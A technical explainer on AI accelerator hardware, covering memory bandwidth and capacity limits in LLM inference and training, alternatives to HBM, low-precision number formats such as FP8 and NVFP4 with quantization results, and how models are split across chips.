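The 288 GB of memory is full at 162 users. The arithmetic for a decode step with that many users takes about 1.5 ms, so the matrix units are idle 90% of the time. More capacity would not help much, because reading the caches alone limits the GPU to 14,300 tokens per second (BW/C) however many users it serves. Decode with this model can become compute-bound on Rubin only if the texts average less than about 950 tokens.

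To keep the cache smaller, model designers have made attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads, and each group of eight shares one set, a design called grouped-query attention. Patel and Singh calculate that for a text of 128,000 tokens, the older Llama 2 7B, which has no such sharing, needs 68.7 GB of 16-bit cache, while Llama 3 70B needs 42.9 GB despite having ten times as many parameters. DeepSeek's models reduce the cache further by storing keys and values in compressed form.

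Capacity can matter more than bandwidth when the weights nearly fill the memory. An H100 has 80 GB, so after loading the 70 GB of weights it has room for seven texts of 8,192 tokens and produces at most 295 tokens per second. Two H100s that split the model have room for 67 texts and can produce 2,800 tokens per second, more than nine times as many, if communication between them takes no time. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *FlashAccel* with Qwen3-32B at 16 bits, which leaves an H100 room for at most eight texts. They measured the effect of batching on an eight-layer version, small enough to leave room for larger batches, and found that throughput rose substantially while each step took only slightly longer.

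Spare capacity also saves prefill work. If a server keeps a conversation's cache after answering, it does not have to process the earlier text again when the user replies. Wang and colleagues cite DeepSeek's figures for one day, when stored caches covered 342 billion of the 608 billion input tokens.

Bandwidth is rarely a problem in prefill. Processing a 4,096-token prompt takes about 8,200 FLOP per byte of weights. Rubin needs at least 33 ms for the arithmetic and 3.6 ms to read the weights. Generating 4,096 output tokens for the same user takes nearly the same number of operations but about 15 seconds, because the weights must be read again for each token.

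### Memory traffic in training

Most of the arithmetic in training consists of large matrix products, which are compute-bound, but several steps between them are not.

Normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size. It takes about four operations per number, or roughly one per byte if the chip reads the vectors once and writes them once in BF16. A simple program might use separate kernels to square the numbers, average the squares, divide by the root of the average and multiply by a learned scale. Together these kernels read or write the whole array seven times, which takes 24 microseconds on Rubin for 4,096 tokens of the example model. A fused kernel reads the array once and writes it once, which takes 7 microseconds.

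The optimizer also does little arithmetic per byte. The common Adam method keeps two running averages for each weight. With 16-bit weights and gradients and 32-bit averages, updating each weight moves 22 bytes and takes about 14 operations. Updating the whole model moves 1.5 TB, which takes 10 ms on a group of eight Rubin GPUs. The update happens only once per training step, so its share of the time depends on how long the rest of the step takes. If 128 such groups share a batch of 4 million tokens, the arithmetic takes at least 0.4 seconds and the update adds 2% to that.

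Attention benefits most from fusion. In an 8,192-token text, each of the 64 heads compares every token with every other, which gives 4.3 billion scores per layer, or 8.6 GB in BF16. An unfused program writes the scores to HBM, reads them back to turn them into weights that sum to one, writes those weights, and reads them again to combine the values. This traffic takes 1.8 ms on Rubin, while the matrix products take about 0.55 ms.

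A fused kernel such as FlashAttention never writes the scores to HBM. It loads a block of queries, then goes through the keys and values block by block, keeping only a running total of the result. Turning scores into weights requires the sum over all tokens, which is available only after the last block, so the kernel keeps a running maximum and a running sum, and rescales the partial result whenever the maximum changes. The remaining traffic is about 0.3 GB, which takes 16 microseconds to move, so attention becomes compute-bound. In the backward pass, the kernel recomputes the scores because storing them for all 80 layers would take nearly 700 GB per text.

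### Alternatives to HBM

Ma and Patterson, who work at Google, argue that current accelerators are poorly suited to decode. Designers build the largest chip they can, with as much arithmetic as possible, surround it with HBM and optimize the network for bandwidth, but decode needs memory bandwidth, memory capacity and low network latency. The example of 162 users supports the point about arithmetic. Ma and Patterson propose research directions and do not test designs, but other groups have since simulated one of their proposals, high-bandwidth flash. NVIDIA has also begun selling racks of chips with large on-chip memories, an approach that Ma and Patterson consider insufficient by itself.

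A useful way to compare memories is by how long a chip takes to read all of its memory once. If this time is much shorter than the acceptable time per token, capacity will usually run out before bandwidth does. If it is longer, the chip cannot use all of its capacity in every step. The table also shows how many units are needed to hold the weights of Llama 3 70B at 8 bits and of Kimi K2, whose trillion parameters take up 1 TB.

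| Unit | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Time to read all | Units for Llama 3 70B | Units for Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (HBM3) | 80 | 3.35 | 24 ms | 1 | 13 |
| Rubin (HBM4) | 288 | 19.2 | 15 ms | 1 | 4 |
| Groq 3 (SRAM) | 0.5 | 150 | 3.3 µs | 140 | 2,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 (SRAM) | 44 | 21,000 | 2.1 µs | 2 | 23 |
| GPU with eight flash stacks (projected) | 4,096 | 12.8 | 320 ms | 1 | 1 |

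Groq and Cerebras built chips that keep a model's weights in on-chip SRAM. A Cerebras chip takes up a whole silicon wafer, and SRAM covers about half of its area. Ma and Patterson note that language models soon outgrew these memories and both companies had to add external DRAM.

NVIDIA has since hired most of Groq's staff and sells racks of 256 Groq 3 chips to work alongside its GPUs. In August 2026 NVIDIA published a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in which a rack produced 3,400 tokens per second from Gemma 4 31B with 100,000 tokens of context, four times the speed of the nearest alternative. A single Rubin GPU could produce at most about 620 tokens per second from the same model at 8 bits, though several GPUs together could go faster. Memory bandwidth is no longer the main limit in the Groq rack, which could read the weights in under a microsecond but took about 290 microseconds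 per token. Passing results between layers and between chips probably accounts for much of the difference.

ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute at Hot Chips* (2026) reports that GPUs still handle prefill and the attention part of decode when used with the Groq rack. Capacity is a good reason for this, since each user's cache for 100,000 tokens of the example model would fill 33 Groq chips. GPUs also remain more efficient when total output matters more than speed. The Groq rack does 315 petaFLOP/s in FP8, a quarter as much as a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs, and has so much bandwidth that arithmetic becomes the limit at a batch size of about four. NVIDIA projects up to 35 times more throughput per megawatt for trillion-parameter models.

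**Separate hardware for prefill and decode.** Many operators already run the two phases on different servers so that a long prompt does not delay other users' output. This also lets them buy different chips for each phase. A chip with Rubin's FP8 rate that only handled prompts of 4,096 tokens would need about 2.1 TB/s to read the weights in time, a ninth of Rubin's bandwidth, so it could use cheaper memory. But the prefill server must then send each prompt's cache to the decode server. For the example model, sending the cache for 8,192 tokens takes about 6 ms over Rubin's connection to the wider network.

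SanDisk has proposed **high-bandwidth flash**, which would stack flash memory the way HBM stacks DRAM, and projects 512 GB and 1.6 TB/s per stack. Flash is much denser than DRAM and keeps its data without power, but it writes slowly, wears out with repeated writes, and takes microseconds to read. Each stack would also draw up to 80 watts. Flash delivers data in pages of about 4 kB, so reaching full speed requires thousands of page reads at once. The published performance results all come from simulations.

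Son, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring High-Bandwidth Flash for Modern LLM Inference*, simulated decode for Llama 3 405B and Llama 4 Maverick with a limit of 100 ms per token. Each model needed at least four GPUs with HBM4 but only one with flash. In groups of eight, GPUs with only flash stacks handled batches 1.7 to 5.3 times as large as those with HBM4. This advantage depended on flash reaching SanDisk's bandwidth target. With speeds based on existing flash, a GPU could read only 280 GB within 100 ms, about as much as HBM holds, and the batches were often smaller than with HBM.

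Flash offers only a modest benefit for a model as small as Llama 3 70B, because both the HBM and flash versions spend most of their time reading caches. With 8,192-token texts and the simulated bandwidth of 12.8 TB/s, the step-time formula gives 7,200 tokens per second for the HBM version and 9,000 for the flash version.

Researchers disagree about whether flash can hold the KV cache without wearing out. Son and colleagues found that over three years most setups would far exceed the 100,000 write cycles that the best flash can withstand. Wang and colleagues consider it feasible, because each of DeepSeek's decode GPUs writes about 27 TB of cache a day and a 1 TB flash device could sustain 55 TB a day for five years. They differ mainly in the load they consider. DeepSeek's GPUs each write 0.3 GB/s on average, helped by a compressed cache, while Son and colleagues assume a GPU that always runs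 a full batch. In the Llama 3 70B example, generating 9,000 tokens per second in answers of 500 tokens means processing 18 new texts per second, which writes 24 GB/s of cache, while 4 TB of flash can sustain only 4.3 GB/s for three years.

Putting only the weights in flash and keeping the caches in HBM is safer. Oliveira, Tavakkol and colleagues (2026) simulated such a design in *FLINT* and found that it needed about a third as many GPUs as HBM alone to stay within 50 ms per token. But even read-only data must be rewritten periodically, because repeated reads slowly disturb neighbouring cells. A block needs rewriting after 100,000 to a million reads. Each decode step with a dense model reads all 1,024 pages of a block, so the block reaches that threshold within about 100 to 1,000 steps. Rewriting takes 55 ms, longer than a whole step, so the design includes a spare section of flash where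 rewriting can happen without blocking reads.

**Computing near memory.** Ma and Patterson also suggest moving arithmetic units closer to the DRAM. Placing them in the bottom layer of an HBM stack would cut the power for moving data by a factor of two to three but leave the bandwidth unchanged. Custom stacks with denser vertical connections could also raise the bandwidth, although heat would limit how much arithmetic they could do. Ma and Patterson are less optimistic about putting processors on the DRAM dies themselves, because software would have to divide a model into pieces of 32 to 64 MB that rarely interact.

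### Memory access in simulations

Simulations need bandwidth too, but many use it less efficiently than decode. A language model reads its weights in long contiguous runs, in an order fixed in advance. The heat simulation is almost as regular. But simulations of car bodies or oil reservoirs often use irregular meshes, where a cell's neighbours can be anywhere in memory. They store the connections as a sparse matrix, which lists only the nonzero entries and their positions. Each entry takes 8 bytes for the value and typically 4 for the position, and the program does two floating-point operations with it, so the intensity is at most 0.17 FLOP per byte.

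The program must also fetch a number from the given position. HBM delivers at least 32 bytes per read, so if the program needs only one 8-byte number, it wastes three quarters of the bandwidth. Renumbering the cells so that neighbours are close together in memory recovers some of that bandwidth. The HPCG benchmark tests this kind of computation and predicts the speed of such codes better than peak arithmetic speed does.

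High-bandwidth flash would be a poor choice for these programs. Reading a random 8-byte number would use only 0.2% of a 4 kB page. Even the regular heat simulation would be slow, because it writes as much as it reads. At the write speed of 0.128 TB/s that Son and colleagues assume for eight stacks, a million steps on a billion cells would take over 17 hours, compared with 14 minutes on Rubin. HBM suits simulations much better, on CPUs as well as GPUs. Hanindhito and colleagues say that Intel's Xeon Max, a CPU with 64 GB of HBM, can speed up older CPU-only codes if their data fits in the HBM.

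### Signs of a shortage

Bandwidth is probably the limit if:

- a profiler shows that the main kernels are memory-bound;
- the time per token for one user is close to the size of the weights divided by the bandwidth;
- storing weights or caches in fewer bits speeds up decode almost in proportion;
- adding users barely lengthens each step until their caches become large;
- each step takes longer than users will accept even though memory is not full.

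Capacity is probably the limit if:

- requests wait in a queue because there is no room for their caches, although each step is well within the acceptable time;
- the server discards caches and has to process the same text again when a user replies;
- the model needs more chips to hold it than to reach the required speed;
- a training run has to recompute many intermediate results or use very small batches on each chip.

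For example, if users accept 50 ms per token and a Rubin GPU with full memory takes 15 ms, more memory would let it serve more people, while more bandwidth would mainly speed up answers for existing users. If one user's tokens take 12 ms each when the calculation gives 3.7 ms, the cause is more likely to be kernel launches, poor overlap or waiting for other chips than memory capacity or bandwidth.

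## Choosing a number format

A shorter number format reduces the number of bytes the chip has to move and the silicon and energy each operation needs, but it increases rounding error. Some parts of a neural network tolerate rounding much better than others, so training and inference programs usually mix several formats.

### What a multiplication costs

A multiplier circuit works like long multiplication. It multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other and adds up the shifted results. Multiplying two numbers with n significant bits each, counting the leading 1, takes n² one-bit products. That is 2,809 for FP64, 64 for BF16, 16 for an 8-bit format with three fraction bits and 4 for a 4-bit format with one. The circuit only adds the exponents, which takes much less area and energy. The area and energy of a multiplier therefore grow roughly with the square of the fraction length.

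Narrower numbers shrink the rest of an arithmetic unit less than they shrink the multiplier. *Dual-Precision Floating Point Multiply-Accumulate Processing Engine for AI Applications* (Kumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a unit that handles one pair of FP8 numbers or two pairs of FP4 numbers per clock cycle. Multiplication takes up only 29% of its area, and the rest decodes the inputs, lines up the products, adds them and formats the result. An FP8 multiplication uses 16 one-bit products, enough for four FP4 multiplications, but the unit performs only two because half of the one-bit products would mix bits from unrelated numbers. FP4 halves the energy per operation, from 0.55 to 0.28 picojoules. The B200's peak rate likewise doubles each time the width halves from BF16 to FP4.

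In decode, any chip can read 4-bit weights and expand them to BF16 before multiplying, so the saving in memory traffic does not require FP4 arithmetic.

### Inside a matrix unit

A matrix unit computes many dot products at once. For each one, it:

1. splits the inputs into sign, exponent and fraction;
2. multiplies the fractions and adds the exponents;
3. finds the largest exponent among the products and shifts the others to line up with it;
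4. adds the products together;
5. adds that sum to the accumulator, a running total in a longer format, usually FP32.

The inputs can use few bits because each product is only a small part of the result, but the running total needs more. When Llama 3 70B multiplies a token's vector by a weight matrix, each dot product has at least 8,192 terms. If each product were 1, a BF16 total would stop growing at 256, while an FP32 total would stay exact up to 16.8 million. The wider accumulator adds little hardware because many multipliers share it.

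Google's TPUs arrange their multipliers in a systolic array, a grid of cells that pass data to their neighbours. In a TPU v5p, each array has 128 rows and 128 columns, and each cell holds one weight. Inputs move across the grid by one cell per clock cycle, while partial sums move down it and gain one product at each cell. Each input read from on-chip memory is therefore used in 128 multiplications. The chip has eight such arrays running at 1.75 GHz, which gives 8 × 128 × 128 × 2 × 1.75 × 10⁹ operations per second, or 459 teraFLOP/s. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores instead fetch small blocks of both matrices for each instruction. This moves more data within the chip but leaves fewer multipliers idle when a matrix's dimensions don't fit the hardware. On a TPU, a matrix with 100 columns leaves 22% of a 128-wide array idle. Both designs take BF16 inputs and add up the products in FP32.

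### The formats

The names of the 8-bit formats give their exponent and fraction bits, so E4M3 has four exponent bits and three fraction bits.

| Format | Bits per number | Exponent and fraction bits | Largest value | Smallest positive value | Shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 16 | 5, 10 | 65,504 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | none |
| BF16 | 16 | 8, 7 | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | none |
| FP8 E4M3 | 8 | 4, 3 | 448 | 0.002 | chosen by software |
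| FP8 E5M2 | 8 | 5, 2 | 57,344 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ | chosen by software |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 | 8-bit power of two for 32 numbers |
| NVFP4 | 4.5 | 2, 1 | 6 | 0.5 | E4M3 for 16 numbers, plus FP32 for the whole tensor |

E4M3 suits weights and activations (the vectors that pass between layers), while E5M2 gives up precision for the wider range that gradients often need. A 4-bit number can take only the values 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with either sign. Block scaling makes 4-bit numbers useful by giving each group of neighbouring numbers a shared scale factor that brings the largest close to 6. The scale factors also take space, so Llama 3 70B needs 39 GB in NVFP4 instead of 35 GB.

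NVIDIA's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) explains why NVFP4 is more accurate than MXFP4, an industry standard. NVFP4's smaller blocks are less likely to mix large and small numbers. MXFP4 also limits its scales to powers of two, and software usually rounds them up so that no scaled number exceeds 6. If the largest number in a block is slightly above 3, the scale rounds up to 1, the number is stored as 3, and the block never uses the values 4 and 6.

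### Quantizing a block by hand

Quantizing means converting numbers to a shorter format. Suppose the largest magnitude in a tensor (the whole array to be converted) is 10.5, and one block of 16 numbers in that tensor consists of the eight numbers in the table below and their negatives.

1. The tensor scale is 10.5 / (6 × 448) = 1/256. This makes the largest block scale equal to 448, the E4M3 maximum.
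2. The largest number in this block is 1.30, so the ideal block scale is 1.30 / 6 = 0.2167. Dividing by the tensor scale gives 55.5. E4M3 values in this range are 4 apart, so it rounds to 56, and the actual scale is 56/256 = 0.21875.
3. Each number, divided by 0.21875, rounds to the nearest FP4 value.
4. Multiplying by 0.21875 recovers an approximation of the original.

| Original | Divided by scale | FP4 value | Recovered | Error |
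|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 5.94 | 6 | 1.313 | +1% |
| 1.08 | 4.94 | 4 | 0.875 | −19% |
| 0.70 | 3.20 | 3 | 0.656 | −6% |
| 0.48 | 2.19 | 2 | 0.438 | −9% |
| 0.30 | 1.37 | 1.5 | 0.328 | +9% |
| 0.16 | 0.73 | 0.5 | 0.109 | −32% |
| 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.5 | 0.109 | +22% |
| 0.04 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 | −100% |

The block takes 72 bits, compared with 256 in BF16. In MXFP4, the scale would round up to 0.25 and 1.30 would decode to 1.5, an error of 15%.

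The number 1.08 has a large rounding error because, after scaling, it falls in the wide gap between 4 and 6. A method called Four Over Six also tries a scale that maps the block's largest number to 4, and keeps whichever scale gives the smaller error. Scaling to 4 would cut the error on 1.08 to about 10%.

A single outlier can wipe out the small numbers in a block. If this block contained 10.5, the scale would be 1.75 and every number with a magnitude below 0.44 would round to zero. Finding the tensor's largest magnitude also takes an extra pass through memory, which offsets some of the time the shorter format saves.

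### Why training tolerates rounding noise

Each training step estimates the gradient from a small sample of text, so the gradient is noisy even before rounding. Rounding errors with random signs mostly cancel, as in the heat simulation, so errors of 10% in 10,000 similar numbers change their sum by only about 0.1%. Training also corrects itself, because each step computes the network's error with its current, rounded weights and then reduces that error. The heat simulation has no such feedback and carries its errors forward.

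This argument fails when the errors share a sign. If rounding turns thousands of small positive gradients into zero, the error in their sum does not shrink. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that biased gradients can accumulate over long runs, so designers of training recipes take particular care to avoid bias.

### The mixed-precision recipe

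The program keeps a **master copy of the weights** in FP32 and makes a lower-precision copy for the matrix products. Without the master copy, small updates would be lost to rounding. BF16 values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 0.6 changes nothing, even if repeated a thousand times. In FP32, those thousand updates add up to 0.1. The master copy of Llama 3 70B takes 280 GB, regardless of the format used for the matrix products.

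FP16 also needs **loss scaling**. A gradient below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ rounds to zero in FP16, so the program multiplies the loss (the measured prediction error) by a large factor such as 1,024 before the backward pass. This multiplies every gradient by the same factor, and the program divides the gradients by it before updating the weights. If a gradient overflows, the program skips the step and tries a smaller factor. BF16 has nearly the range of FP32 and does not need loss scaling, which is the main reason it replaced FP16 in most training.

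Accumulating in higher precision also matters outside the matrix units. Programs usually sum gradients from different parts of a batch, and from different chips, in FP32.

**Stochastic rounding** removes bias by rounding up or down at random, with the nearer value more likely. In FP4, ordinary rounding always turns a scaled gradient of 0.1 into 0. Stochastic rounding turns it into 0.5 one time in five, so the average is right. But it makes individual errors larger, and in NVIDIA's tests on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, using it on weights or activations made training diverge, so NVIDIA uses it only for gradients.

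FP4 training also needs a way to handle outliers. NVIDIA multiplies small groups of numbers by a Hadamard matrix, which spreads a large value over the group. For example, (8, 0, 0, 0) becomes (4, 4, 4, 4). The program transforms both inputs of a matrix product, so the two transforms cancel in the result.

Finally, some **sensitive layers stay in higher precision**. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model whose embeddings (the vectors that represent each token), attention projections and last 15% of layers stayed in BF16, while most other layers used NVFP4. The final layers seem to need more range and precision than FP4 offers, and NVIDIA found larger errors in their gradients.

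### Evidence from training runs

FP8 training is now common. DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, showed that FP8 training worked at large scale. The model has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The matrix products used E4M3 with one scale for every 128 activations and one for every 128-by-128 block of weights. DeepSeek found that its GPUs kept only about 14 bits in FP8 running totals, so its software moved the totals to FP32 registers after every 128 terms.

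The table shows the relative gap in loss between short formats and longer ones. The FP8 row comes from DeepSeek's tests on smaller models. The 2025 NVFP4 results come from NVIDIA's pretraining study, the 1-trillion-token runs of 2026 from Agrusa and colleagues, and the last row from NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026).

| Model | Format | Tokens | Baseline | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16B and 230B mixtures of experts (2024) | FP8 | about 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.25% |
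| 12B (2025) | NVFP4 | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1%, rising to just over 1.5% at the end |
| 8B (2025) | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 | 1.5% |
| 8B (2025) | MXFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 | 2.5% |
| 8B (2026) | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| 30B mixture of experts (2026) | NVFP4 | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| 550B mixture of experts (2026) | NVFP4 | 20 trillion | short BF16 branches | under 0.4% |

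In the 2025 comparison, the MXFP4 model needed 36% more tokens to close a gap of one percentage point with NVFP4. Closing a similar gap between NVFP4 and BF16 could therefore cancel part of the speedup. Benchmark scores suggest that the lower precision matters less. The 12B model scored 62.58% on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, compared with 62.62% for its FP8 version. On programming, it scored 56.7% compared with 59.5%, though NVIDIA suspects that part of this difference is noise.

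The figure for the 550B model is not directly comparable with the others because NVIDIA did not train a second model of this size entirely in BF16. Instead, it took copies of the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens and trained each for another 74 billion tokens in BF16. These branches started from weights trained in NVFP4, so they may understate the full gap. The gap fell to 0.03% in the last branch, but only because both versions had begun to diverge.

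Agrusa and colleagues came closer to BF16's training loss than NVIDIA's 2025 recipe did, by 0.24 percentage points for the 8B model and 0.36 for the 30B model. The biggest gain came from combining a less noisy alternative to stochastic rounding with Four Over Six in the backward pass. Training loss varied by at most 0.06% between repeated runs, too little to explain the improvement. But only one of six benchmark scores for each model changed by more than the noise.

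With every layer quantized, the 8B model's training diverged after 300 billion tokens. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) nevertheless trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 without exempting the first or last layers, then finished in BF16. Dory's unusual design keeps its vectors at a fixed length, which may limit outliers. NVFP4 made its training only about 20% faster than BF16, although the hardware's peak rate is at least four times as high in FP4. Quantization takes time, and much of a training step consists of other work.

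Many academic tests are too short to show which recipe is best. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026), for example, tests a 0.6B model trained on 100 billion tokens and a 7B model trained on 50 billion, with FP4 simulated on older GPUs. Agrusa and colleagues found that the ranking of recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and that weaker recipes often looked better at first.

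### Precision in scaling laws

Scaling laws are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and training data. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, added the number of bits, P, after training 465 small models:

loss = A × N_eff^(−α) + B × D^(−β) + E, where N_eff = N × (1 − e^(−P/γ))

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. Low precision acts like a loss of parameters. If γ were 2, for instance, a model with 8-bit weights would behave as if it had 98% of its parameters, and one with 4-bit weights as if it had 86%. Quantizing the activations and the KV cache adds a similar factor for each.

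A separate term covers the loss added by quantizing a model after training it in BF16. This loss grows roughly as a power of D/N, the number of training tokens per parameter, and rises exponentially as the number of bits falls. It may grow with D/N because each weight holds more information when a model is trained on more data. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 214 tokens per parameter and the 8B version on almost 1,900, so quantization should degrade the smaller model more. Past some point, further training would make the quantized model worse.

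Researchers disagree about the best precision for training. The 2024 study found that it does not depend on the computing budget unless model size is fixed. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that the best precision rises with the computing budget, and that low precision limits how much data a model can usefully learn from. Smaller scaling blocks raise that limit. The 2024 law was fitted mainly to integer formats, and the 2025 study found that it predicted floating-point results poorly. The largest models in the 2024 study had 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 26 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the data in NVIDIA's largest runs. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) describes understanding of the subject as still mostly empirical. These laws are therefore better guides to trends than to a choice between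 FP8 and FP4 for a large model.

### Quantizing for inference

Training in NVFP4 keeps the master weights in FP32, so it does not in itself produce a 4-bit model. NVIDIA measured its 12B model's benchmark scores in BF16. To serve a model in a short format, developers usually quantize the finished weights, a step called post-training quantization. They run a few hundred sample texts through the model to find the typical range of its activations and choose scales to match. For weights, they can search for the scale with the smallest error, since they do this only once. Activations change with every input, so the chip scales each block by its largest value.

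For Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion parameters, this took less than two hours on eight B200 GPUs. Software estimated how sensitive each layer was and assigned it NVFP4, FP8 or BF16. The mostly 4-bit version kept a median of 99.8% of the BF16 scores, but some tasks lost more:

| Benchmark | BF16 | FP8 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 83.73 | 83.63 | 83.33 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 42.05 | 41.38 | 40.83 |
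| Multi-Challenge (instructions over several turns) | 55.23 | 54.35 | 52.80 |
| RULER (finding facts in a million tokens) | 91.64 | 91.43 | 91.60 |

NVIDIA tested Nemotron 3 Ultra at averages from 4.85 to 7.19 bits per number. Only a long-text reasoning score changed clearly, rising from 62.3 at 4.85 bits to 64.7 at 5.03 bits, when some layers moved from FP4 to FP8. More bits brought no further gain. At 5.03 bits, the weights take about 346 GB, compared with 1,100 GB in BF16.

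Smaller models can lose more accuracy, especially if every layer uses FP4. *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that a 7B reasoning model lost 2.3 to 4.8 points on three benchmarks. The developers then trained the quantized model to imitate the original's outputs. Training on only programming data recovered 44% to 69% of the lost points and took about 0.8 billion tokens, far fewer than the original training.

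### How short formats fail

| Failure | How to detect it |
|---|---|
| Overflow | Infinities or invalid values in the gradients, a loss scaler that keeps skipping steps, or many numbers at the format's maximum |
| Underflow | A growing share of gradients that are exactly zero |
| Outliers | Large differences between original and recovered numbers in a few blocks or layers |
| Divergence | Loss and gradient size rise together and do not come back down |
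| Late accuracy loss | A growing gap to a higher-precision copy as training ends, or lower scores on long tasks |

Nemotron 3 Super suffered from underflow, and by the end of training 7% of its weight gradients were exactly zero. In tests on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zeros as BF16, and switching back to BF16 returned the number to normal. The cause was mainly blocks that mixed large and small weights. A trillion tokens before Super's learning rate (the size of the weight updates) began to fall, the developers also switched a copy of the model to 8-bit precision and trained it for 1.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved but benchmark scores did not, so they stayed with NVFP4.

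Training of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice. The first divergence came after about 8 trillion tokens, when engineers had begun to sum the gradients of the output layer in BF16 to save time. The part of the model that predicts tokens further ahead contributed only small amounts to those gradients, and BF16 rounded them away. The loss for those predictions spiked before the main loss did, which helped to identify the cause. Training recovered after NVIDIA restored an earlier checkpoint and went back to summing the gradients in FP32.

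The second divergence came at about 16 trillion tokens. Continuing in BF16 did not prevent it, which suggests that FP4 arithmetic was not the immediate cause, though earlier training in FP4 might have contributed. NVIDIA never found the cause, but avoided the problem by going back to 15 trillion tokens, lowering the learning rate sooner and ending the run at 20 trillion.

The 12B model's gap widened late in training, from under 1% to over 1.5%, as the learning rate fell. Switching to BF16 for the last 18% of training closed the gap, and switching only the forward pass to BF16 reduced it to 0.5%.

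A low-precision format can make a model less efficient without lowering its benchmark scores. Nemotron 3 Super has layers that keep a running summary of the text and update it after every token, so rounding errors build up as they do in a simulation. Storing this summary in FP16 instead of FP32 left programming scores about the same but made answers up to 40% longer, which would cancel much of the gain in speed. Stochastic rounding reduced the increase to about 2%.

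### Choosing a format

For **training**, BF16 is the safe choice for small models and new designs. FP8 suits large runs on chips that support it, since its loss is close to BF16's. NVFP4 suits developers who can do long test runs and fall back to higher precision. They should also check how much faster it would be. If 15% of the matrix work stays in BF16 on a Rubin GPU, that part takes 61% of the arithmetic time and the average rate is about 16 petaFLOP/s. An FP8 recipe that leaves 5% in BF16 reaches 15 petaFLOP/s. Running the sensitive 15% in FP8 instead of BF16 would raise the NVFP4 recipe to 30 petaFLOP/s. NVIDIA suggests 8-bit formats as an alternative for these layers, but its published runs mostly used BF16.

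For **inference**, the hardware narrows the choice. The developers of *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) made an FP8 version for the H100's generation, which has no FP4 arithmetic, and an NVFP4 version for Blackwell. Which numbers to shorten then depends on what limits the service:

- If one user's decode speed matters most, shorten the weights. NVFP4 weights would cut Llama 3 70B's minimum time per token on Rubin from 3.6 to 2.1 ms.
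- If memory is full, 4-bit weights help even without FP4 arithmetic. An H100 would have room for 30 texts of 8,192 tokens instead of seven, and could produce about 1,260 tokens per second instead of 295 if expanding the weights took no time.
- If caches dominate, shorten those. With 162 users on Rubin, going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights shortens each step by only 11%.
- If prefill is the bottleneck, both weights and activations must be in the short format, because the chip's FP4 rate applies only when both inputs are. This could halve the 33 ms that Rubin needs for a 4,096-token prompt in FP8.

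A sensible order is to try FP8 first, then NVFP4 for the largest layers. If scores drop, the most sensitive layers can return to FP8 or BF16. If that is not enough, training the quantized model to imitate the original may recover some of the lost quality. The tests should include long texts as well as short benchmark questions, and should also measure the length of answers.

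## Sizing the links between chips and between servers

Training Llama 3 70B takes about 1.1 TB of memory for the weights, gradients, master copy and optimizer data, which nearly fills four Rubin GPUs before they store any intermediate results. Finishing in a reasonable time takes thousands of chips, which must exchange data at every step. How much they exchange depends on how engineers divide the model.

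### Ways to divide a model

The fastest links connect accelerators within a server or rack and form the scale-up network. Slower links connect servers or racks across the whole machine and form the scale-out network. *AI Compute Architecture and Evolution Trends* (Liang, 2025) also uses the term "scale-across" for links between distant data centers.

The table shows what chips exchange during training. The sizes are for Llama 3 70B in BF16, except in the last row, because this model has no experts.

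| Parallelism | What each chip holds | What it sends | How often | Usual network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The whole model | Gradients, 140 GB | Once per step | Scale-out |
| Sharded data | A small part of every layer | Weights and gradients, 1.7 GB per layer | Three times per layer | Scale-out |
| Tensor | A slice of every weight matrix | Partial sums, 16 kB per token | Four times per layer | Scale-up |
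| Pipeline | A group of consecutive layers | Token vectors, 16 kB per token | Once each way between groups | Scale-out |
| Expert | Some of the experts | Token vectors and the experts' results | Four times per layer | Scale-up, or both |

Data parallelism divides the batch among the chips, so the gradients are all they have to exchange.

Tensor parallelism splits each matrix product among chips. In a feed-forward block, each chip holds some columns of the first weight matrix and the matching rows of the second. It can compute its share of the intermediate values alone, but its output is a partial sum, so the chips must add their outputs before the next block. Attention blocks work the same way, with the heads divided among the chips. The forward pass therefore needs two such sums per layer, and the backward pass needs another two.

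If eight Rubin GPUs split the model this way, each sends about 9.2 MB per token. Sending this takes 6 microseconds over the scale-up network and 46 microseconds over the scale-out network, while the arithmetic takes 33 microseconds. Tensor parallelism therefore rarely extends beyond a server or rack. Even inside a rack of 72 GPUs, if more than about 39 GPUs share each layer, the exchange takes longer than the arithmetic.

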